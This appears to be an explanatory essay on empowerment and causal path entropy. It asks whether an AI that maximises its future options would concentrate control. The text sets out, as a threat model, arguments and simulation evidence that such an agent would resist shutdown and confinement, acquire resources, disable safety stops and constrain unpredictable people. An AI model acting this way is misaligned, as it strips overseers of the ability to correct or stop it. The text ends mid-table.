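# Whether an AI that maximises its future choices would concentrate control

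## What it means to maximise future choices

An option-maximiser is an artificial agent whose final goal is to keep or enlarge the range of futures it can bring about. Other things being equal, it prefers an open room to a locked one and a charged battery to a flat one. Researchers have studied small agents of this kind since 2005, mostly in simulation, as a way to get sensible behaviour from a machine without giving it a specific task.

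The goal of maximising future choices rewards an AI for controlling its surroundings, but people live in those surroundings and want some control over them too. One view is that a highly capable AI with this goal would gather control until people had little left. Others answer that an agent can have options without using them, or that designers could make it maximise people's options instead. Much of this disagreement depends on exactly what the agent maximises.

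Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the everyday intuition behind this goal in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without one. The same goes for being rich, healthy or free. On this account, all of these make a person better prepared, and the number of options a person has is a workable proxy for how prepared they are.

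The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster had earlier stated the idea as a rule, which Pangaro quotes in *Invitation to Recursioning* as "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Von Foerster meant it as a personal ethical rule. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he kept "Thou shalt" for moral codes and "I shall" for ethics. Pangaro reports that he also disliked replacing "choices" with "options", because it suggested a large and arbitrary assortment. His rule is therefore only loosely linked to a machine's objective. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* (2020), written from within empowerment research, criticises both that link and the habit of grouping several different measures under one name. The rule also doesn't specify whose choices should grow. For all the measures below, the designer must pick an agent or a system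 before calculating anything.

### Options as an end and options as a means

Nearly every agent with a goal has some reason to value options. A machine does better with a working arm and an unlocked door whether it has to fetch coffee or tea. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as survival and resources. Turner and colleagues proved related theorems using a measure they call POWER, which is how well an agent could do from a state on average across many possible goals. Their theorems concern agents that want options as a means to a goal.

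An option-maximiser's final goal is to have options, so it behaves differently from a machine built to fetch coffee when options have to be given up. The coffee machine will hand over its money, or go through a door that locks behind it, if that gets it the coffee. An option-maximiser goes through the door only if it would have more possible futures on the other side. Salge and colleagues warn designers that an agent that maximises options will not seek out the state a designer wants if that state is not rich in options.

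An agent's goal is different from the designer's reason for giving it that goal. Biologists similarly separate the proximate cause of a behaviour (the animal is curious) from its ultimate cause (curiosity helped its ancestors reproduce). Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) apply this distinction to machines in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. A designer may make a robot seek options only because options tend to be useful. But options are still the robot's final goal, so it will keep pursuing them even when they are no longer useful to anyone.

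### Empowerment

The best-developed measure of options comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They started from the board game Othello, where players improved once they noticed the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. They saw sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account as versions of the same thing. But the number of moves is a poor measure of control, because two moves may have the same result, and the result of a move may vary from one occasion to the next. Control depends on how far the agent's choice of move determines what happens next.

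Klyubin and colleagues based their definition on the theory of communication, in which a sender picks a signal and a receiver gets it, perhaps garbled. Here the sender is the agent now, the signal is what it does, and the receiver is the same agent a little later, observing the result.

1. Fix a horizon, $n$: how many steps ahead the agent looks. Let $A$ stand for a sequence of $n$ actions, and suppose the agent is free to choose any such sequence.
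2. Let $S$ be what the agent observes at the end of the sequence. In many versions $S$ is the state of the world itself.
3. Write down the probability $p(s \mid a)$ of each outcome $s$ after each action sequence $a$, starting from the present situation. This table of probabilities is the channel.
4. Suppose the agent picks sequences with probabilities $p(a)$. The mutual information between actions and outcomes is

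$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$ is the entropy of the outcome, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

5. Choose $p(a)$ to make that quantity as large as possible. The maximum is the channel capacity, the largest amount of information that can pass reliably from actions to outcomes, and it is the agent's empowerment:

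$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions could pass to its later observations or to later states of the world. One bit corresponds to a reliable choice between two outcomes, and two bits to a reliable choice among four.

In step 4, empowerment increases with $H(S)$, which is large when many different outcomes are possible, and decreases with $H(S \mid A)$, which is large when the agent cannot predict the outcome even if it knows its own action. A greater variety of outcomes therefore adds to empowerment only to the extent that the agent's actions determine which one occurs.

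In a deterministic world the formula collapses into counting. Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so nothing remains uncertain once the action is known and $H(S \mid A) = 0$. What is left is to maximise $H(S)$. Entropy over a set of $N$ outcomes is greatest when all are equally likely, and the agent can arrange that by picking one action sequence for each outcome it can reach and giving each the probability $1/N$. The entropy is then

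$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{N} = \log_2 N.$$

Empowerment in a deterministic world is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach.

### A grid with five moves

An agent stands on a floor of square cells. At each step it can go north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it walks into a wall, it does not move. Klyubin and colleagues used a maze with these five moves, but an empty room is enough to show how the number of future choices varies.

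| Position | Steps ahead | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open floor | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Switched off | any | 1 | 0 bits |

There are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 cells to end on, because some sequences, such as "north, then east" and "east, then north", finish in the same place. The maximisation in step 5 corrects for this overlap. An agent that chose among all 25 sequences at random would end up back where it started one time in five, and its actions would carry about 3.54 bits. If it instead chose at random among 13 sequences, one for each cell, every destination would be equally likely and its actions would carry the full 3.70 bits.

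The last row needs no special rule. A switched-off agent has one possible future whatever action is put into the formula, and the logarithm of one is zero. An agent walled into a single cell also scores zero. Salge and colleagues (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. An agent that maximises empowerment is therefore averse to death without a separate penalty for dying.

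Walls reduce the number of cells that can be reached, by an amount that depends on the starting position. In the original ten-by-ten maze, with a horizon of five steps, the cells ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from about 11 reachable cells in the worst position to 46 in the best. On open floor, 61 cells would be reachable.

### How an agent acts on the measure

So far empowerment is only a score attached to a situation. To turn it into behaviour, the agent considers each action it could take now, works out the situation that would follow, calculates the empowerment of that situation, and takes the action with the highest result. If an action could lead to several situations, the agent averages over them. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, write the rule out in full; in simplified notation it is

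$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{w'} p(w' \mid w, a)\,\mathfrak{E}_n(w'),$$

where $w$ is the present state of the world and $w'$ a possible next one.

Suppose an agent with a horizon of two steps starts in the corner of a large empty room, where it can reach 6 cells. From either neighbouring cell along the wall it could reach 8, so it moves to one of them. From the next cell along the wall it could reach 9, but from the cell diagonally out from the corner it could reach 11, so it moves to the diagonal cell. Its next two steps increase the number of cells it can reach to 12 and then 13. It now has two cells between it and each wall, and no neighbouring cell would let it reach more, so it has no reason to move.

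The actions used to score a cell should not be confused with the actions the agent takes. The distribution $p(a)$ that achieves the channel capacity is part of the scoring, and describes what the agent *could* do from a cell to demonstrate its control. The agent actually moves to the cell with the best score. Salge and Polani (2017) stress this distinction in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to a human sharing a world with a robot, likewise uses the maximising distribution to score a state, not to predict what the human will do.

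*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *potential* empowerment, the capacity defined above, from *effective* empowerment, the information an agent's actual behaviour passes to the future. In the paper's example, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which every trail is available, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails, taking a different one for each "skill" they have learned. Most empowerment methods in machine learning that work at scale, with images or complicated robot bodies, maximise the effective kind, so evidence about what they do bears only indirectly on an agent that maximises potential empowerment. Here, "empowerment" means potential empowerment unless otherwise stated.

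Even within the potential kind, there is no single "number of options" for a given agent in a given place, because theCount depends on what the designer chooses to measure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the designer pick which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, and adds noise to the agent's sensor because capacity could otherwise be infinite in a continuous world. *Goal Revelation* counts whole trajectories instead of endpoints. On the grid, that change alone raises the two-step score on open floor from 3.70 bits to 4.64, since all 25 sequences trace different routes, and raises the score in the corner from 2.58 bits to 3.46.

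A state with more empowerment is not always more useful. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward revealed later, provided the rewards are drawn without favouring any state. But this bound does not rank situations. In their counterexample, one starting point lets the agent choose reliably between two outcomes, and another lets it aim at any of three but sometimes miss. The first has more empowerment, but the second gives a better average return once the reward is known. In continuous worlds the gap can grow without limit. A state can have unbounded empowerment and be nearly worthless for adapting to any smoothly varying reward, because its many possible futures are distinguishable but almost alike. An agent that wanted options for their own sake would seek out such a state, while one that wanted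 them as a means would pass over it.

### Causal path entropy

A second measure came out of physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, asked what would happen if something pushed a physical system, at every moment, towards the states from which its future could unfold in the most diverse ways. They take the system's present state $x(0)$, consider every path $x(t)$ it might follow over a time $\tau$, and calculate the entropy of the paths:

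$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr\big(x(t) \mid x(0)\big)\,\ln \Pr\big(x(t) \mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

Here $X$ labels the set of paths that start from the present state, $\Pr(x(t) \mid x(0))$ is the probability that the system follows a given path from there, the integral runs over all paths, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. This quantity, the causal path entropy, is low when the system is almost certain to follow one path and high when the probability is spread over many paths.

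The push is a force that points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0},$$

where $X_0$ is the present state. Two numbers fix everything. The horizon $\tau$ sets how far ahead the paths run, and the "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets how strong the push is. In the simplest of their simulations the force drove a particle in a box to the middle, the place farthest from the walls, where random motion could carry it along the greatest variety of paths. That is much like the agent leaving its corner. No actual physical law produces this force. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied it in simulation, and they suggest that a real agent might estimate it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world.

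Causal path entropy resembles empowerment but measures something very different. It measures how varied the paths are that a system might follow, regardless of who or what selects them, whereas empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent could select. The formula for causal path entropy has no separate terms for actions or observations. It also uses the system's path probabilities as they are, while empowerment is calculated using the distribution over actions that shows the most control.

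The two measures respond differently to randomness. If a system and its environment are both deterministic, only one path leads on from each state, and Wissner-Gross and Freer note that their force vanishes. Empowerment still works in that case, where it reduces to counting the states the agent can reach. If the grid floor is instead so slippery that each of the five moves lands the agent on one of the five nearby cells at random, with equal chances, the paths are as varied as one step allows. But knowing the action doesn't help predict where the agent will land, so $H(S)$ and $H(S \mid A)$ are both 2.32 bits and empowerment is zero.

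Salge and colleagues (2013) therefore describe causal path entropy as a simpler "proto-empowerment". The difference matters for the question of control because a machine that maximised path entropy could in principle do well by staying somewhere with a lot of noise it could not influence. This would not work for a machine that maximised empowerment, which also fits the definition of an option-maximiser more closely, since that definition is about futures the agent can *bring about*. An argument that works for one measure may not work for the other, so it needs checking first.

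### What would count as concentrating control

Concentration of control here means that one agent, or a few, can settle important outcomes and others can no longer prevent or reverse this. A rise in a machine's empowerment is not by itself a concentration of control. For example, the agent that left its corner more than doubled the number of cells it could reach without taking anything from anyone.

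Disempowerment is a fall in someone's ability to affect what happens, whether or not anyone intended it. It is closer to concentration of control, but still not the same thing. Suppose a person stands in the corner of the grid, with three cells within reach in one step, counting their own. If a machine stops on one of the two neighbouring cells, the person is left with two cells, or one bit. If a second machine stops on the other, the person is left with only their own cell, or zero bits. The person has been disempowered, even if neither machine aimed at that. Whether this is also concentration of control depends on whether the loss can be reversed. It can be if the machines step aside when asked, or if somebody else can move them. If they stay and nobody can move them, they have determined where the person stands, and the case fails to meet the definition of concentration of control only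 because the outcome is trivial.

Empowerment gives the same weight to every distinguishable outcome, however much it matters to people. An agent that can choose among thirteen patches of floor scores 3.70 bits, while an agent that can only decide whether a city has electricity scores 1 bit. People cannot tell from these scores which agent they should worry about. Nor does one agent's gain always reduce another's empowerment. Salge and colleagues (2013) survey work on several agents that includes settings where one can raise its empowerment only at another's expense, and others where agents that each pursue their own empowerment all end up with a great deal. Showing that an option-maximiser's score would go up is therefore not enough to show that it would concentrate control. One would also have to show that it would gain control over outcomes that matter to people, and explain why people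 could not take that control back.

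## The case that such a system would take control

The case for danger tries to supply both missing steps from the objective itself. In its strongest form it doesn't depend on malice or on a programming error. It rests on five premises:

1. Shutdown or confinement leaves an agent with few options, or none.
2. Resources, tools and access to more of the world add options.
3. An agent never finishes the task of having options, so it has no natural stopping point.
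4. Other agents can take its options away.
5. A capable enough agent works all of this out and acts on it, because nothing in its goal weighs against doing so.

If all five held, the agent would gather control over whatever added to its options, including computers, money, electricity and people's cooperation. It would also guard this control against anyone who could take it away, so people could not reverse the change.

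Writers on AI risk more often make a similar argument about machines with ordinary goals, which would seek options only as a means to those goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. To keep deliveries efficient, it might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its own computing resources and resist shutdown at critical periods. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this argument doesn't establish that catastrophe would follow. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but it doesn't follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it. Someone who predicts catastrophe must also show that the machine would pursue power even if that meant disempowering humanity.

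That objection is serious for the supply-chain manager, whose designers may have given it other goals. It is much weaker for a pure option-maximiser, which has no other goal to weigh against a gain in options. The argument for danger is therefore stronger for option-maximisers than for machines in general, but it applies to fewer machines.

The argument might apply to some systems that nobody meant to build. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose user wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful, and an agent that mistakes useful steps for valuable ones will score points for taking them. It then has a reason to stay on and keep scoring, so self-preservation becomes an end in itself, against the user's wishes.

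### Shutdown and confinement

The claim about shutdown follows almost directly from the definition of empowerment, which is zero for an agent that can no longer affect anything. Confinement reduces empowerment by an amount that depends on how strict it is. An AI that could only answer yes or no to ten questions would have at most ten bits of empowerment over those ten answers, and a connection to the internet would give it far more.

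*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) points out a technical gap in the simple formula, which treats the agent as a box outside the world that can always send any signal. A real machine is part of the world, and someone can unplug it. It will count unplugging as a loss only if its model of the future includes its own hardware. Cannell expects any powerful system to need such a model anyway, in which case the gap offers people little protection.

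An AI that does not seek power for itself can also resist shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an agent that maximises people's power instead of its own, but is still expected to refuse a pause sometimes.

### Why more would always be better

The agent on the open floor could reach 13 cells in two steps and scored 3.70 bits. If it acquires a lamp that it can switch on or off without using up a move, it can reach each cell with the lamp on or off, so there are 26 outcomes and the score is 4.70 bits. A second lamp raises the score to 5.70. Every independent switch adds one bit, and the tenth adds as much as the first. This measure has no diminishing returns, whereas people usually get less from each extra possession.

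However, empowerment can never exceed the logarithm of the number of available action sequences (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*). An agent with five moves and a two-step horizon has 25 sequences, so it could not score more than 4.64 bits, however much it owned. The lamp raised this limit by adding new actions. The limit hardly matters for a machine that communicates in text, because a 1,000-character message from a 32-character alphabet allows 5,000 bits.

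Cannell also points out that one of the messages a person could type today would hand them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. They have no way of working out which, but a measure that counts every possible message treats the money as already within reach. A machine using that measure would gain nothing by actually acquiring the money. It would have a reason to acquire things only if it counted just the actions it could work out how to take. Cannell again expects capable systems to do this.

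The weakest part of this step is the inference that an agent for which more is better will never stop acquiring. The agent in the empty room stopped once it was far enough from the walls. Similarly, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), an empowerment-maximising agent swings a hanging pendulum upright by pushing as hard as its motor allows for roughly ten to thirteen seconds, then holds it there with very small corrections. A defender can reply that an empty room and a pendulum contain nothing to acquire. In a richer world, the best attainable state might be one in which the agent already controls a great deal. An agent that had stopped acquiring would also still have a reason to guard what it had.

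### Other agents as a threat

Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down automatically whenever a person comes too close. Its empowerment is zero within that distance, so a person can eliminate it just by walking over. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would keep away. That takes nothing from the person, but this robot could only move. If it could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism, the same objective would have favoured doing so, because the robot could then have operated near the person too.

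A companion character in a dungeon game behaved in much the same way. The player could shoot arrows, and the character always stayed out of the line of fire. Salge recalled in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) that it was "very afraid of you". The researchers had programmed it to expect random actions from the player, so it always assigned some probability to being shot. They fixed this by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would never do anything that removed all of the character's options.

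The fix changed what the character expected but not its goal. That works in a game with a friendly player. But if a person intends to switch a machine off, the machine's assumption that it can trust them is false, and a capable machine would have many opportunities to find that out.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and describes how a system might restrict other agents rather than just avoid them. In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program to play Othello, a game that later helped to inspire empowerment. The program improved greatly once it took account of how many more moves it had than its opponent. After that, nobody in Hibbard's university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves. Hibbard concludes that a machine maximising any utility function will try to increase its own options and reduce those of competing agents. A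 system that advised millions of people might do this by not telling them about choices it didn't want them to make, or by stirring up peer pressure.

Two differences limit how far these examples apply to an AI that maximises its options. Hibbard's machine seeks options as a means, and Hibbard adds that it will manipulate people only if doing so raises its expected utility. Designers could in principle write a utility function that counts against manipulation. Othello is also a contest in which one player must lose, and the program's formula subtracted the opponent's moves. The formula for empowerment has no such subtraction, so an option-maximiser gains nothing from a person's loss in itself. It would restrict people only where their freedom threatened its own options or where it could use what they had.

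A machine that maximises only its own empowerment could do a great deal of harm. Cannell describes it as the pure form of the dangerous AI that neither loves nor hates people and "simply does not care". It would seek knowledge, wealth, influence and its own survival. It would even value social status, because much of what anyone can achieve depends on other people's help. Cannell instead proposes a machine that maximises other people's empowerment, and describes the selfish one for contrast.

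### Wissner-Gross's reversal

In the TEDx talk *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross (2013) suggested that the urge to control all possible futures might come before intelligence, and that intelligence might emerge from this "control-grabbing" (quoted from the transcript on the subtitling site Amara). Stories about dangerous machines usually have the opposite order, in which someone builds a very clever computer and it then decides to take over.

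Earlier that year, in the io9 interview *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross had said that AIs might be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", because a process that keeps its futures open also avoids confinement. An AI able to rewrite itself might keep doing so, getting better and better at maximising its future possibilities. Wissner-Gross had no general answer when asked whether such a superintelligence would be friendly. He pointed to automated trading systems, which compete with each other for scarce resources and have become somewhat indifferent to the human economy. But he thought cooperation would emerge wherever it opened up more futures than competition.

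The argument for danger depends only on there being one capable machine that maximises its options, however it came to be intelligent. It doesn't depend on the reversal, which, if correct, would make every sufficiently intelligent machine an option-maximiser, whatever its designers intended. Nor would a theory of where intelligence comes from settle whether an option-maximiser takes control away from people.

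The interview also contains the nearest thing to an observed escape. In an early version of the balancing experiment, an agent on a pogo stick "broke" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way. Wissner-Gross compared this to an AI trying to break out of its box. It is better evidence of a fault in the simulator than of an attempt to escape, because programs that optimise very different quantities also find such faults, and this agent gained no access to anything outside the simulation.

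### What the 2013 simulations did

The published simulations are modest. Wissner-Gross and Freer began with the particle that moves to the middle of its box. They compared it with a particle that drifts at random. The drifting particle's most likely position stays where it started, so the added force causes the centring.

The next example was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. An upright pole can be moved to any other angle with little energy, so more paths are open to it. Spinning the pole continuously would also produce many angles, but mostly in one direction of spin, so there would be less variety overall. The cart raised and balanced the pole only when the force was strong enough to lift it and the horizon was longer than the time the pole would take to swing through a half-circle.

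In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stood for an animal and was too big to enter a tube. One small disc lay outside the tube and another was stuck inside. Under the causal entropic force, the large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the stuck one and freed it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around. In a fourth simulation, two discs pulled on a string together.

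These results give some support to the first two premises. The cart keeps the pole out of a position that leaves fewer options, and the large disc gains access to an object it couldn't reach before. But none of the simulations includes a person or an off switch, and no agent loses options to another. The discs and the cart also don't have to learn how their world works, since the force comes from the simulator's own rules of motion. The paper does suggest that agents of this kind might be seen as "competing to consume future histories", but it offers this as an evolutionary analogy, not as a result of the simulations.

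Wissner-Gross claimed much more in public. He told Inside Science that the work was "a grand unified theory of intelligence". A promotional video for his software, Entropica, credited it with passing animal intelligence tests and earning money by trading stocks, though the narration makes clear that the stock was simulated.

### Objections to the simulations

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker* in 2013. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) reports their complaint that the physics was "made up", because real particles do not look ahead and choose the path that leaves most paths open. Ball, a science writer, at first protested and still defends the paper, arguing that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented rule. But after watching the Entropica video, Ball came to share much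 of their scepticism about the wider claims.

Whether nature follows the rule matters little for the question of control, because engineers could program a machine to follow it. A more relevant objection is that the impressive behaviour depends on how someone sets up and describes each simulation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* described the method as running the simulation, seeing where the discs end up, and only then calling them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. On this account, much of the intelligence belongs to whoever chose a quantity that happens to produce clever-looking behaviour when maximised.

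Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, makes a more fundamental mathematical objection. If time moves in steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. In the simpler examples, that uncertainty comes from random kicks whose size doesn't depend on where the system is. The total is then the same from every starting point, so it rises in no direction and the force is zero. Kappen concludes that the force as defined cannot explain the particle or the cart and pole. He argues that bouncing off the walls doesn't change this, because a reflected path is the mirror image of one that carries straight on. The tool-use puzzle might escape the objection if some of the moving parts are hidden from the calculation, but the paper doesn't mention this requirement.

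The best reply to both objections comes from work on empowerment, which uses a different formula. Jung and colleagues found that an agent maximising empowerment could perform two balancing tasks without being told to. Looking only three steps ahead, it could keep a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions. With five steps, it could swing a two-jointed pendulum into a handstand and balance it there. They also cite earlier studies in which sensible behaviour emerged in quite different settings, and argue that the effect does not depend on one well-chosen example.

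They concede part of the objection about the set-up, though. If the task were to hold the pendulum at some arbitrary slant, the agent would fail because it would swing the pendulum upright anyway. All the tasks it did well in were "survival-type scenarios", where the main aim is to avoid states in which the agent can do nothing.

This concession weakens the grand theory of intelligence more than it weakens the argument for danger. A theory of intelligence has to explain how an agent achieves all sorts of goals, including arbitrary ones. The argument for danger depends on the agent being good at staying operational, which it was in these experiments. The experiments did not test whether it would stay operational at other people's expense.

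### Where the disagreement lies

Shutdown is bad for an option-maximiser by definition. It is also fairly certain that tools and access add options, although how many they add depends on what the designer counts as an option and how far ahead the machine looks. Jung and colleagues note that an agent will usually miss a "gateway", a place that opens up a new region of possibilities, if it lies further ahead than the agent looks.

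The claim that the agent would never stop is much more open to dispute. An agent can have an option without using it, and seizing control might close off more futures than it opened. People can switch a machine off, but they can also repair and power it, and Salge and Polani expect an agent that foresaw such help to be drawn towards people. If people and the agent could gain options together, the agent would have less reason to restrict anyone.

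The last premise assumes that the machine can predict what people will do and what its own acquisitions will be worth, and that its designers have given it no second goal that protects people. More capable machines will probably be able to make these predictions. Whether a machine has a protective goal depends on what its designers choose to build and on whether training produces the goal they chose.

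## The case from prediction: why unpredictable people become obstacles

A person can reduce an option-maximiser's options just by being unpredictable, even if they never switch it off or compete with it for anything. An outcome adds to an agent's empowerment only to the extent that the agent can bring it about on purpose, and someone who interferes at unpredictable moments makes that harder. An agent that only maximised its options would therefore have a reason to reduce this unpredictability, even when the person is friendly.

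In the formula $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, such interference increases $H(S \mid A)$, the uncertainty left after the agent has chosen its action. Salge and Polani point out that the agent's own ignorance has the same effect as noise in the world. A stranger with perfectly regular habits is at first as bad for the agent as one who acts at random, because the agent hasn't learned the habits yet.

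### A lamp that someone else can flip

Suppose an agent can set a lamp to on or off. Before the agent next looks at the lamp, a person flips it with probability $p$, and the agent cannot see whether they did. If the agent chooses on and off equally often, the lamp ends up on half the time, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit whatever $p$ is. Once the action is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the person flipped the lamp. That uncertainty is the binary entropy of $p$:

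$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Choosing on and off equally often is also the best the agent can do here, because the person treats both settings alike. Its empowerment is therefore

$$\mathfrak{E} = 1 - h(p).$$

If the person never touches the lamp, the agent has 1 bit. If they flip it one time in ten, $h(p)$ is 0.47 and the agent has 0.53 bits, so occasional interference removes almost half its control. At $p = 0.5$ it has 0 bits, because the lamp's final state no longer depends on what the agent did. If the person always flips the lamp ($p = 1$), the agent has the full bit again, because it can set the lamp to off and the person will turn it on.

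A predictable person can still be an obstacle. Suppose someone always turns the lamp on, whatever the agent did. The agent can predict the outcome exactly, but only one outcome is possible, so $H(S)$ and the agent's empowerment are both zero. Better prediction therefore helps an agent with people who act erratically, but not with people who reliably undo its choice.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot react, because the original definition of empowerment has the agent fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a "closed-loop" version, in which the agent chooses among policies that respond to events. Suppose the agent can only press the lamp's switch, and it gets one chance to press before the person's turn and one after. If it must decide both in advance, a person who flips the lamp one time in ten reduces its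 empowerment to 0.53 bits. If it can look at the lamp before the second decision, it keeps the full bit. The original measure therefore overstates how much an agent that can respond quickly loses to unpredictable people.

### How the agent could get its control back

The agent whose lamp gets flipped one time in ten is missing 0.47 bits, which it could recover in several ways. It could move to another room with a lamp that nobody touches, or get the person out of the house. It could put a locked cover over the switch, or pay the person to leave the lamp alone. It could also predict when the person will flip it. Any of these would restore the full 1 bit if it worked perfectly, so they all get the same empowerment score, although they are very different for the person.

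Prediction can help the agent even if the person's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the person flips the lamp only on evenings when they finish a book, about one evening in ten. An agent that can see how many pages are left can tell each evening whether they will flip it, so it has the full bit every evening.

Predictions are rarely perfect. If the agent still has a 1% chance of being wrong, its empowerment is 0.92 bits, and locking the switch would add the other 0.08. Good prediction therefore reduces the incentive to constrain people but doesn't remove it. Whether the agent acts on the remaining incentive depends on how else the person affects its options. Someone who also repairs the agent may add far more than 0.08 bits to its empowerment, and they might stop repairing it if it locked the switch.

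An agent can also use prediction to take control away from people. If it foresees that someone will flip the switch, it can set the lamp the opposite way beforehand, so that the flip produces the result the agent wanted. The person can still flip the switch but no longer decides whether the room is lit. Salge and Polani describe control over a single shared thing like this as a limited resource.

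The lamp example shows that an option-maximiser has a reason to reduce its uncertainty about people. But this reason alone doesn't make it prefer restricting people over learning about them or leaving them alone, so the example isn't enough to support the case for danger.

### A robot and a game companion

Salge and Polani's simulation gives some evidence that a robot can predict people's movements instead of avoiding them. The simulated robot's empowerment falls to zero where a nearby person triggers its safety stop. Salge and Polani calculated its empowerment around the same person using two models of how the person would move over the next three steps. The more accurate model assumed that the person was heading in a particular direction. This moved the area where a safety stop was predicted and sharpened the difference between good and bad positions, because the person added less noise.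 The robot could then stay closer to the person without losing as much empowerment, provided it kept to the side they were moving away from.

A robot that has to learn about people as it goes may never find out that they are reliable. At first it predicts them poorly, so it keeps its distance and doesn't get the experience it needs to predict them better. Salge and Polani expect that such robots might at first be averse to other agents, and suggest that a robot would need something like the socialisation that animals and children go through.

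The companion in the dungeon game avoided its player until its designers added the "trust" assumption. In the lamp example, this would be like telling the agent that $p$ is zero without checking. The agent's estimate of its own control goes up just as it would if someone had locked the switch, but the person can still flip the lamp. (The companion also sometimes shot its player, but this was because it looked only a few steps ahead.)

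Neither simulation cleanly tests the argument from prediction, because the robot and the companion could lose all their options at once. An agent has reason to avoid being stopped or killed even when it knows exactly when that would happen. Both simulations also left out most of the responses available in the lamp example.

Ji and colleagues gave their agents a wider choice of actions in Crafter, a simplified survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agents maximised empowerment over the contents of their own inventory. Without any reward for doing so, they learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, and early in training one built a shelter from plants and crafting tables to keep the creatures out. But these creatures attack the agents, and an agent loses all empowerment when it dies. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward just for staying alive. It too concentrated on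 survival skills, though it didn't learn the more complex crafting. The benefit of staying alive is therefore enough to explain how the empowerment-maximising agents treated their enemies. The experiment doesn't show how they would treat a harmless but unpredictable creature.

### Agents that minimise surprise

Unpredictable people are a more direct problem for agents whose goal is to avoid surprise. The best-known theory of such agents is active inference, from neuroscience, which holds that an agent acts so that its observations match what it expects and prefers.

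Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built a simpler agent on a related idea. It keeps a running model $p_\theta$ of the situations it has been in during the current episode. Its reward for reaching a new situation $s$ is

$$r(s) = \log p_\theta(s),$$

which is higher the more familiar the situation is. This might sound like a recipe for doing nothing, but Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, where new blocks keep falling, the agent learned to clear rows and stopped losing. In a game based on the shooter *Doom* it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

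The "HauntedHouse" maze comes closest to a problem with other agents. Enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors into a room they cannot enter. The doors are in different places each time. The trained agent accepted more surprise early on, while it searched for the doors, in return for much less later. It found the room only when it was given an extra reward for exploring.

*Transactive control* uses economic signals, such as prices, to influence when people use electricity. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small SMiRL reward to a controller's ordinary energy reward, and energy use became more consistent over the simulation. This is a mild and possibly useful example of a machine making its surroundings more predictable by influencing behaviour.

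Option-seeking and surprise minimisation agree about the second term of the empowerment formula, $H(S \mid A)$, which both want to be small. They disagree about the first. An option-seeker wants $H(S)$ to be large, so that many outcomes are available. A surprise minimiser wants it to be small, so that the same thing keeps happening. The lamp shows the difference if both agents look at it only after the person has had their turn:

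| What the person does | Option-seeker's empowerment | Lowest uncertainty a surprise minimiser can achieve |
|---|---|---|
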